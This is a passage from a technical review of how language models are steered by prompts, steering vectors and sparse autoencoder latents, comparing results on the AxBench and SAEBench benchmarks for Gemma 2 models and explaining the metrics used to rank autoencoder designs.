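One objection to the ranking is that prompting may win because Gemma 2's developers trained the model to follow prompts but not to respond sensibly to a vector added at layer 20.

In the 2025 post *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu, AxBench's lead author, says that prompting has become the standard way to control a model because models are heavily trained on instructions, and that researchers should always start with it as a baseline. Prompts also need little memory or computation. Wu estimates that, for a typical model with 7 billion parameters, a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory that holds a 4,096-token context and adds well under 1% to the computation. A steering vector uses less memory, but the saving is too small to make up for worse answers.

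This is a good reply if the goal is to control a model. But losing to prompting is weak evidence about whether an SAE has found something the model uses, because a prompt can draw on everything the model has learned about following instructions. DiffMean and ReFT-r1 are better comparisons for that question. Like the SAE, they add one direction at one layer and get no direct help from the model's training to obey prompts. The SAE still loses to DiffMean by 0.074 and to ReFT-r1 by 0.378 on average. Both methods had the real advantage of labelled examples, but the objection is about a different advantage.

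AxBench's requests also suit prompting because none of them conflicts with the concept. Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the requests to tell the model to avoid the concept. Prompting then became the weakest of the methods they compared, and steering vectors were better at overriding the new instruction. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, when the aim was to suppress a concept, their vectors resisted jailbreaks (adversarial prompts) that defeated suppression by prompting. Prompting's first place on AxBench is therefore a poor guide for a developer worried about uncooperative users.

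Prompting and steering can also be combined. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions about format, such as writing a set number of sections. With prompting alone, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions, and adding their single-layer steering method raised this to 93.1%. On the 2B model, the figure rose from 66.8% to 83.2%, although the answers became less coherent.

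### Could the judge be misreading the concepts?

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives only a short, automatically generated label for each concept. If a latent's label is wrong, steering with that latent may produce exactly what it represents and still score 0. Even with a correct label, the judge can make mistakes, such as missing a concept that an answer expresses without using the label's words.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may recognise concepts more easily in some methods' responses than in others. This would be more serious than an error that affects every method equally, because it would favour some methods over others. A model told to write about debugging will probably use the word "debugging", while a vector may lead it to describe errors and fixes without using the word. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the example responses for the supervised methods, so finetuning and ReFT-r1 learn to express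 each concept as the judge would. Training on another model's responses would reduce this similarity. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which evaluates steering on the same 500-concept task, uses new examples from DeepSeek-V3.2.

IFEval offers a partial check on GPT-4o-mini's scores, because a script decides whether each answer follows its instruction. Prompting still beats a single fixed direction there, so its lead is not just a result of how GPT-4o-mini scores answers. Without any steering or instruction, Gemma-2-9B meets the format requirement 11.4% of the time. The close copy of ReFT-r1 raises this only to 13.4%, while prompting reaches 85.7%. On the 2B model, the close copy has almost no effect (10.7% against 10.6%).

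The check is a harder test of steering than AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the steering factor at 1 instead of searching for the best value, and five of the twelve types of format instruction include a detail, such as the number of sections, that one direction per type can't convey. They didn't test SAEs, so the check doesn't show whether the judge scores them unfairly.

### Where the best scores now stand

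Several later methods use AxBench's Gemma 2 concepts and its scoring. The table shows their results on three of the four original settings, with prompting and LoReFT for comparison. A dash means the papers give no score for that setting.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 |
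| RePS, LoReFT | – | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | – | 0.905 |
| HyperSteer | – | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | – | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS, the method from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trains on pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. The model learns to prefer the response with the concept when steered towards it, and the other response when steered away. At layer 20 of the 9B model, a single vector trained this way scores 0.892, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1. Its developers tested RePS on models of up to 27 billion parameters, including some from the newer Gemma 3 family.

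PrOSV, from Bao and colleagues, steers only four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt. The steering factor and direction are learned together during training, so there is no need to search for a factor for each concept afterwards. PrOSV beats prompting by 0.105 at layer 10 of the 2B model but still trails it by 0.170 on the 9B model.

HyperSteer scores slightly higher than prompting on both models. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to generate the steering vectors. This network starts as a copy of Gemma 2 with its later layers removed. It takes as input a description of the concept and Gemma 2's activations on the user's request, so it can produce a different vector for every combination of concept and request. A version given only the description scores 0.512 on the 2B model, about the same as ReFT-r1, while the full version scores 0.742.

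The full version of HyperSteer trained on about 16,000 concepts, and the table shows its scores on those concepts with new requests. On 500 unseen concepts, it scored 0.608 on the 2B model and 0.934 on the 9B model, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. So HyperSteer matches prompting only on concepts it trained on, but it can still produce a useful vector for a new concept without new training examples, which ReFT-r1 can't do.

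A-PSR has the highest scores in the table, and Heyman and Vandeputte described them in May 2026 as the best yet on both layer-20 sets. They started by measuring what a steering prompt does to a model's activations. They ran the same response through the model with and without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method learns how hard to push from the activation itself:

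$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \,\max(0,\; h \cdot u + b)\; z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $u$ and $b$ determine how strongly to apply it at each token. A-PSR does this at every layer and trains all the layers together to reproduce the activations the prompt would have caused.

Much of A-PSR's advantage comes from acting at every layer. Trained with the same objective, a constant push at one layer scores 0.311 on the 2B model and 0.903 on the 9B model, while a constant push at every layer scores 0.783 and 1.053. The rest of the advantage comes from letting the strength vary by token. A-PSR beats prompting because it expresses the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model this also makes its answers noticeably less relevant to the request.

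The two methods that beat prompting on the 9B model both depend on prompts. HyperSteer turns a written description into a vector, and A-PSR learns to imitate the effect of a prompt. Their results show that changing activations can work at least as well as prompting, but they are much weaker evidence for the original hope that one direction at one layer would be enough. Among methods that use one fixed direction per concept, PrOSV has the best single-layer result on the 9B model, at 0.905.

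A high AxBench score is also weak evidence that steering preserves the model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards various concepts while it solved school-level maths problems. Its accuracy was 93.0% without steering and 88.6% with a steering prompt. Vectors applied at every token scored 0.821 on AxBench with ordinary training and 0.886 with preference training, but they reduced accuracy to 8.6% and 4.2% respectively. With PrOSV, accuracy was 67% to 68%. AxBench can miss this kind of damage because its judge rates relevance and fluency but doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

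## Whether the steering result judges the autoencoder or the choice of latent

SAEs averaged only 0.165 out of 2 on AxBench's steering task, but each score depends on a single latent, which AxBench chose by its automatic label. The low average could mean that SAEs contain few directions that steer well, or that the labels point to the wrong ones. Later studies got much better steering from the same family of SAEs by choosing latents differently, so the choice of latent explains at least part of the result. But they also left out concepts that the SAEs handled badly, so they don't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user names.

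The argument from AxBench's scores to the claim that SAEs steer badly needs four premises:

1. The latent represents the concept, in the sense that strengthening the latent makes the model express it.
2. The automatic label describes the latent correctly.
3. Adding the decoder direction is a good way to steer with an SAE.
4. The SAE suits the model it steers.

### Does the SAE suit the model?

Wu and colleagues had to use base-model SAEs on the instruction-tuned 2B model, but had matching SAEs for the 9B model. DiffMean always gets its directions from the instruction-tuned model, so if the mismatch did much harm, the SAEs should trail DiffMean by more on the 2B model than on the 9B model. They trail it by about 0.074 on both. The comparison isn't clean, because the two models also differ in size and the 9B model's SAEs are wider, but it gives no sign that the mismatch did serious harm.

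*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) provides more direct evidence. The researchers replaced Gemma-2-2B's activations with the reconstruction from a base-model SAE and measured the increase in text-prediction loss. It was 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the instruction-tuned model, a difference of less than 3%. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar transfer in a diffusion language model, except at the deepest layer.

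Both of these tests measure reconstruction, and an SAE could reconstruct well while one of its latents steers badly. But steering across versions has also worked in one case. In *Steering LLMs?*, Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen steered the instruction-tuned 9B model at layers 17 and 32, with far better results than AxBench's. Gemma Scope has no instruction-tuned SAEs for those layers, so the SAEs they used must have come from the base model.

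### Is adding a direction the wrong intervention?

Anthropic's researchers usually steer by clamping a latent, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. AxBench adds the latent's decoder direction instead, and Wu and colleagues compare the two in an appendix. Let $d$ be the decoder direction, $m$ the latent's maximum recorded activation, $z$ its activation on the current token and $\alpha$ the steering factor. Adding the direction gives

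$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha m\, d$$

Clamping changes the latent from $z$ to $\alpha m$, rebuilds the activation, and then restores whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the change to this one latent cancels out, which leaves

$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha m - z)\, d$$

Both methods push in the same direction and differ only by $z$, which is zero on most tokens because the latents are sparse. They should therefore score about the same, but clamping averaged about 0.09 and adding averaged 0.165. The gap was widest on the 2B model (0.063 against 0.177 at layer 10) and had almost disappeared at layer 31 of the 9B model (0.120 against 0.140).

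Wu and colleagues also noticed that small clamping factors affected the model much as large ones did, which the equation doesn't predict. This is possibly because their printed formula for $z$ omits the threshold that sets weak activations to zero. Without it, $z$ would be nonzero on nearly every token, and wherever $z$ was negative, subtracting it would add steering even when $\alpha$ was tiny. The omission may just be shorthand, but it is a reason to be cautious about the clamping scores.

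AxBench's main results use the intervention that scored higher, so the choice of intervention didn't put SAEs at a disadvantage. The source of $m$ also made little difference. Taking it from the benchmark's own texts instead of Neuronpedia lowered the average from 0.165 to 0.152.

### Do the labels describe the latents?

Wu and colleagues write that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor performance.

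SAE-A is a good test of how much the labels matter, because it ignores them and picks the latent that best detects each concept. This greatly improved detection, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. More accurate labels for what activates each latent would therefore probably not have fixed the SAEs' poor steering result.

### Latents that respond and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures separately whether a latent responds to certain tokens and whether it makes the model produce them. It first projects the latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens, and keeps the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most as a set $L$.

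The input score measures whether the latent responds to the same tokens that it promotes. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 texts that strongly activate the latent and find the token in each with the highest activation. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether strengthening the latent really makes the model more likely to produce its tokens. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strengthen the latent by a large amount. They then find the token in $L$ that the model now ranks highest as the next token, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

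$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary is so large that the term in brackets is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the output score is roughly the probability of the latent's best token under steering.

Latent 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it does nothing at low strength, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Latent 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength makes the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

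Few of the latents they sampled scored highly on both measures. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. AxBench used one layer from each of these regions in both models. SAEs steered slightly better at the earlier layer of each model, as did DiffMean, by a wider margin. Relative to DiffMean, the SAEs therefore improved with depth, scoring about 60% as much at the earlier layers and 85% to 89% as much at the later ones. This is what one would expect if more of the later latents affect the output.

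Arad and colleagues then applied their output score to AxBench's pairs of concepts and latents on the 9B model and removed every pair whose latent scored below a threshold.

| Steering score on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
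| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but much of it was there before any filtering. In their own experiment, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest the higher starting score could come from different instructions or instability in the judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the answers, whereas AxBench used GPT-4o-mini.

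Arad and colleagues also calculated the score differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test answers, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is all about the concept but ignores the request, another answers the request without mentioning the concept, and both are fully fluent. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging first gives 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, which combine to 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, so it favours their SAEs over the methods whose scores they copied from AxBench. The filtered SAE's lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is therefore unreliable.

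A bigger problem is that the filter removes a concept from the average instead of finding a better latent for it. In the sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. If a filter kept 40% of AxBench's concepts and the rest counted as failures, a score of 0.546 would fall to about 0.22. By contrast, ReFT-r1's average includes all 500 concepts.

Still, a filter like this could help someone predict whether a latent will steer well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting latents by a related measure of their effect on the output raised the SAE steering score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.142 to 0.289. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their own method selected latents for steering on AxBench better than the output score did.

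The results of Liu and colleagues also support the distinction between responding and producing. They used a language model agent to describe what activates a latent and what strengthening it does to the output. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. A latent might respond to cats, for instance, but promote words like "cute" and "lovely". The label "cats" would correctly describe its input, but under that label it would score lower on AxBench for producing affectionate words.

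### Starting from the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that the SAE's latents already fit, instead of testing the latents attached to a list of concepts. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by subject. They ran posts from 11 forums through the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and recorded the share of tokens on which each latent was active. They counted a latent as predicting a tag when this share exceeded a threshold.

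To match latents with tags, they used a calibrated version of the F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts with the tag that the latent flags, $FN$ is the number it misses, and $FP$ is the number of posts without the tag that it flags. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$. Ordinary F1 has $c = 1$, which makes scores hard to compare between common and rare tags. The calibration rescales false alarms as if every tag appeared on the same share of posts, $\pi_0$, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is then about 10, so each false alarm counts as much as about ten missed posts. This weighting favours latents that almost never fire on posts without the tag.

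They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They then steered by clamping, with 20 requests for each pair, and chose a strength for each pair using answers other than the ones they scored. On several forums, the average came close to AxBench's LoRA score, which is about 0.6 on this model, but prompting still did better.

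The most convincing part of the study is its control, in which Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia labels. These scored about as poorly as in AxBench, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a more generous judge or from clamping. The random latents came from less sparse SAEs than the selected ones, but the pipeline worked about as well on less sparse SAEs. Arad and colleagues' scores, by contrast, were already well above AxBench's before filtering.

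Jørgensen and Hansen offer another explanation for AxBench's low scores, which is that it used a single steering strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept. The control also makes this explanation unlikely, because Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure chooses a strength for each pair and the random latents still did badly.

They also tested the choice of latents separately from the quality of the labels. With their original Neuronpedia labels, the selected latents still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score requirement. Removing that requirement from the full pipeline had only a modest effect. Latents that closely match a human-chosen subject seem to be unusually good at steering. This is a little surprising given SAE-A's failure, but SAE-A had to find a latent for every concept on AxBench's list, even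 when the best match was poor.

### How much the selected concepts prove

Jørgensen and Hansen's SAEs have about 131,000 latents each, so the pipeline keeps 50 pairs out of millions of possible combinations of latent and tag. Their results show that *some* latents steer well, which AxBench's average might have led people to doubt, but not how often a user who starts with a concept will find a good latent for it. AxBench tests this for 500 concepts at each layer.

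The tags are also easier concepts: one selected tag is "dinosaur", while an AxBench concept might be "references to debugging processes and tools". Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, so some of the SAE's improvement comes from the easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that, on the rating for expressing the concept, the gap between SAE steering and prompting almost closed for the chosen latents but stayed wide for the random ones. Easier concepts alone should help both methods, so this is good evidence that the chosen latents produce their subjects.

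The remaining gap in the overall score must then come mostly from fluency and relevance. When the "China" latent was clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful in research than in products.

Some of their results may be slightly inflated because they adjusted the pipeline using concept ratings from seven of the forums at layer 32. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums for these adjustments, and they found mostly similar effects across forums. But the pipeline did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so the positive result is limited to Gemma.

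Their examples also show the judge making mistakes, though the effect on scores may be small. When they steered with a latent labelled "ornithology", the model described Walt Disney as a small bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. They list four more mistakes in an appendix, including one where a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish. In three of the four, the judge also gave 0 for fluency or relevance, so a correct concept rating wouldn't have changed the overall score. Students in a small trial tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings, but the trial found no clear bias towards particular methods.

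### Steering with several latents

All of these experiments steer with one latent at a time, but a single latent may be too narrow. SAEs often split a broad concept into several latents, so one might respond to praise for films and another to praise for food. Strengthening either would capture only part of positive sentiment.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this idea with sets of latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. They ranked latents by how differently they behaved on contrasting examples, such as positive and negative text, and steered with the top 100. They then made 32 versions of this set, each with half of its latents replaced by random lower-ranked ones. Some of these versions steered better than the original, so the highest-ranked latents weren't always the most useful. Their method adds latents with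 directions similar to those of the top-ranked ones, and this usually raised success by a percentage point or two.

With this addition, sets of latents succeeded on 46% to 51% of sentiment tests on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 42% for the difference-in-means vector and 39% for the unsteered model. The sets were also slightly better than the vector at making text less toxic, and about as good at resolving conflicts between the model's knowledge and the text in its prompt. SAEs did better here than in AxBench, where they lost to DiffMean, but the tests cover only three broad behaviours. The method also needs labelled examples and loses much of the appeal of a single latent with a readable meaning.

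None of these studies searches the whole SAE for the latent that best *produces* each of AxBench's concepts and then reports the average over all 500, including failures. SAE-A searches the whole SAE, but for the latents that best detect each concept. The output-score filter measures a latent's effect on the output, but only accepts or rejects the latent it is given. A full search would show how much of the 0.165 is due to AxBench's choice of latents and how much to the SAEs themselves. It looks feasible as a first step, since Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds on one GPU to compute an output score. At that rate, scoring all 16,384 latents of a narrow Gemma Scope SAE would take a little over a day.

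## Autoencoder quality: what SAEBench measures and which designs win

AxBench took all its SAEs from Gemma Scope, which uses a single design, so the SAEs' low scores don't show whether another design would do better. SAEBench compares seven designs on Gemma-2-2B. At the sparsities researchers usually choose, the Matryoshka design leads on five of the eight metrics, although several other designs reconstruct the model's activations slightly better. Researchers had mostly judged new designs by reconstruction, and if they had used only that standard, they would have passed over Matryoshka even though it separates concepts best.

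### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations at each L0. But making an SAE's latents harder to interpret can improve its reconstruction at a given L0.

Karvonen and colleagues give the example of one latent for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short". Write $u$ for the direction that represents "starts with S" and $v$ for everything else the model represents about "short", so that the activation on "short" is $u + v$. An SAE can rebuild this perfectly in two ways:

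1. The "starts with S" latent has direction $u$, the "short" latent has direction $v$, and both fire.
2. The "short" latent has direction $u + v$ and fires alone. The "starts with S" latent fires on other S-words but stays silent on this one.

The second solution uses one latent instead of two. This lowers Gemma Scope's loss by $\lambda$ every time "short" appears, with no loss of reconstruction quality, so training favours it. But the "starts with S" latent now has an exception that its label doesn't indicate, and anyone who uses it to find S-words will miss "short".

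This is called feature absorption, and it can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The exceptions are often arbitrary. For example, a latent might fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S but not on the other 5%.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two related problems. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a general punctuation latent. In feature composition, a single latent for "red triangle" replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Both reduce the number of active latents, but both also remove a concept that the language model may use.

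### The seven designs

Karvonen and colleagues varied the width and sparsity of their SAEs as well as the design. The widths were 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents (4k, 16k and 65k), or about 2 to 28 latents per dimension of Gemma-2-2B's activations. For each design and width, they aimed for six values of L0, from 20 to 640. Some designs can only approximate a target, and the measured values run from about 20 to 1,000. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports 252 SAEs in the released suite, half of them for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

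Six of the designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. The original ReLU design, which penalizes activation strength, and JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, are already familiar. P-anneal starts with the ReLU penalty and gradually changes it during training to better approximate a count of active latents. Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their strengths. TopK needs no penalty because it keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, with an average of $K$ per token, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

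The seventh design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, uses the same rule but has to rebuild the activation from each of its nested subsets. Apart from an auxiliary term, Bussmann and colleagues give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. For the 65k SAEs, $\mathcal{M}$ contains 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

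This penalizes absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is number 40,000. Only the largest of the five reconstructions can use the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", the other four reconstructions all lack the direction $u$, and the omission adds to the loss in each. The smallest subset therefore tends to learn general concepts and keep them intact, while later latents add detail. The extra reconstructions lengthen training by about 50%.

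### Reconstruction and readability

Loss recovered is the traditional measure. It asks how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H$ is the model's prediction loss, which is lower for better predictions. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss with the real activations, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstructions and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activations. If these three losses were 2.5, 2.6 and 12.5, respectively, the score would be 0.99.

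Replacing the residual stream with zeros damages the model so much that even a mediocre SAE scores close to 1 on this metric. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.990 for a Gemma-2-2B SAE trained on 500 million tokens and 0.980 for one trained on only 5 million. Differences in the third decimal place can therefore matter, though they provide little information about the latents.

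Automated interpretability measures how well short descriptions predict when latents activate. GPT-4o-mini describes 1,000 randomly chosen latents using the procedure outlined earlier. For each one, it then reads 14 new passages and predicts which will activate the latent. Four of the passages activate it, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions. If none of the random passages happened to activate the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would get 10 out of 14 right, or 0.71. A typical score of 0.83 is only 0.12 higher.

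### Finding a concept in a few latents

Sparse probing measures whether a known concept corresponds to a small number of latents. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography, the language of a document or the topic of a news article. For each task they:

1. average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text;
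2. pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative training texts;
3. train a classifier on those $k$ latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts.

SAEBench uses $k$ of 1, 2 and 5, and concentrates on 1. AxBench's SAE-A also used labelled texts to choose a latent, but SAEBench uses 4,000 training texts per task instead of 144, and its texts mostly come from real sources.

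The absorption metric uses the first letters of tokens because they are easy to check. For each letter, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe on the model's activations and treat its direction $p$ as the model's true representation of the letter. They then find the main latents for the letter, starting with the one that detects it best and adding another only if that raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. An SAE that splits a letter into separate latents, such as one for capital S and one for lower-case s, therefore need not lose points.

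On a given token, latent $i$ contributes $c_i = a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the letter's direction, where $a_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If the main latents $M$ contribute less than the full activation contains, other latents may be making up the difference. The absorption score for that token is the share that comes from those other latents, $A$:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} c_i}{\sum_{i \in A} c_i + \sum_{i \in M} c_i}$$

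If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the token "short" and the "short" latent contributes 3, absorption is 0.75. If the "starts with S" latent does not activate, absorption is 1. Karvonen and colleagues average absorption over all test tokens the probe classifies correctly, then subtract the result from 1 so higher scores are better.

By default, $A$ includes any active latent that points even slightly towards $p$, however little it has to do with spelling. The team chose this because absorption is often partial and several latents may share it. As a result, the score includes cases where the letter's direction is just scattered across many latents, as well as clear cases of absorption like "short".

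### Changing one concept without the others

The other four metrics test whether someone can use latents to change or remove one concept and leave related ones alone.

RAVEL, which SAEBench adapts from an earlier benchmark of the same name, does this with facts about cities and Nobel laureates. The aim might be to make the model place Paris in Japan while still believing that Parisians speak French. Karvonen and colleagues encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copy some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris:

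$$f_{\text{new}} = (1 - m) \odot f(\text{Paris}) + m \odot f(\text{Tokyo})$$

The mask $m$ contains a 0 or 1 for each latent, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. SAEBench trains the mask on 7,000 labelled examples, decodes the new latents and lets the model continue the text. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. An intervention that changed nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so 0.5 is a more sensible reference point for the final score than 0.

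The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can be used to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that fire often on texts about hazardous biology and rarely on Wikipedia articles, then clamp them to negative values whenever they fire. They try 16 combinations of settings and discard any that lower accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as US history, below 99%. The score comes from the best remaining setting and rises as the model gets more of the biology questions wrong. The metric is narrow because Gemma-2-2B answered only one of the existing question sets well enough for it to be usable.

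Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data. Karvonen and colleagues take biographies of professors and nurses and keep only the male professors and female nurses. A classifier trained on these can use profession, gender or both. It does badly on a balanced set because it tends to label female professors as nurses and male nurses as professors.

The next step is to remove gender and see whether the classifier recovers. A separate probe, trained to recognise gender, shows which latents contribute most to that distinction. Karvonen and colleagues set the top 20 to zero and test the classifier on the balanced set again. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

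$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the change and $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards. $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.5.

An SAE can fail this test by spreading gender over hundreds of latents, so that removing 20 leaves most of the bias in place. It can also fail by mixing gender with profession, perhaps because a "nurse" latent has absorbed "female", so that removing the gender latents also removes information about who is a nurse. Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero instead of clamping them to extreme values because a few strongly clamped latents can change a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept. The full metric covers four pairs of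 professions and four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment replacing gender for the products.

Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. It uses one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. Removing the latents for accountants should damage the accountant probe and leave the other four alone. If $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after removal of the latents for class $i$, then

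$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i = j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

A drop of 0.20 for the intended probe and 0.02 for the others gives a score of 0.18. The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores. The calculation here follows *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit that found both SCR and TPP too unreliable to use.

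### The ranking

The table gives the leading design on each metric for 65k SAEs with L0 between about 40 and 200. The example scores show the scale of each metric. They are not from the leading designs but from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports them for its SAE trained on 500 million tokens, with an L0 of about 81.

| Metric | A high score means | Example score | Leading design |
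|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstructions preserve the model's predictions | 0.990 | BatchTopK (L0 below 100) |
| Automated interpretability | Descriptions predict when latents fire | 0.831 | No clear leader |
| Sparse probing, one latent | A single latent identifies a concept | 0.731 | Matryoshka |
| Absorption (subtracted from 1) | General latents have few exceptions | 0.750 | Matryoshka |
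| RAVEL | One fact changes and others survive | 0.584 | Matryoshka |
| Unlearning | Biology knowledge goes, other knowledge stays | 0.168 | No clear leader |
| SCR, 20 latents | Removing a bias leaves the real signal | 0.261 | Matryoshka |
| TPP, 20 latents | Removing one class leaves the others | 0.019 | Matryoshka |

The clearest difference is in absorption. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE was only slightly worse at reconstruction, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations compared with 72% for BatchTopK. At higher L0, this gap mostly disappears when reconstruction is measured by the language model's predictions instead of its raw activations.

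Sparse probing is the weakest of Matryoshka's five wins. Scores fall within a narrow range, and the SAEBench paper lists Matryoshka as the best design there, but the team's web page calls it only "near best". Matryoshka's advantage also depends on sparsity, and above an L0 of 200 it is often no better than the other designs.

ReLU, the oldest design, scores worst of the seven designs on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But with 65k latents and an L0 above 200, ReLU SAEs have the best one-latent probing scores in the suite, and they are about as good as the others at unlearning. They could suit someone who wants a single latent that detects a profession and doesn't mind hundreds of other latents firing on each token.

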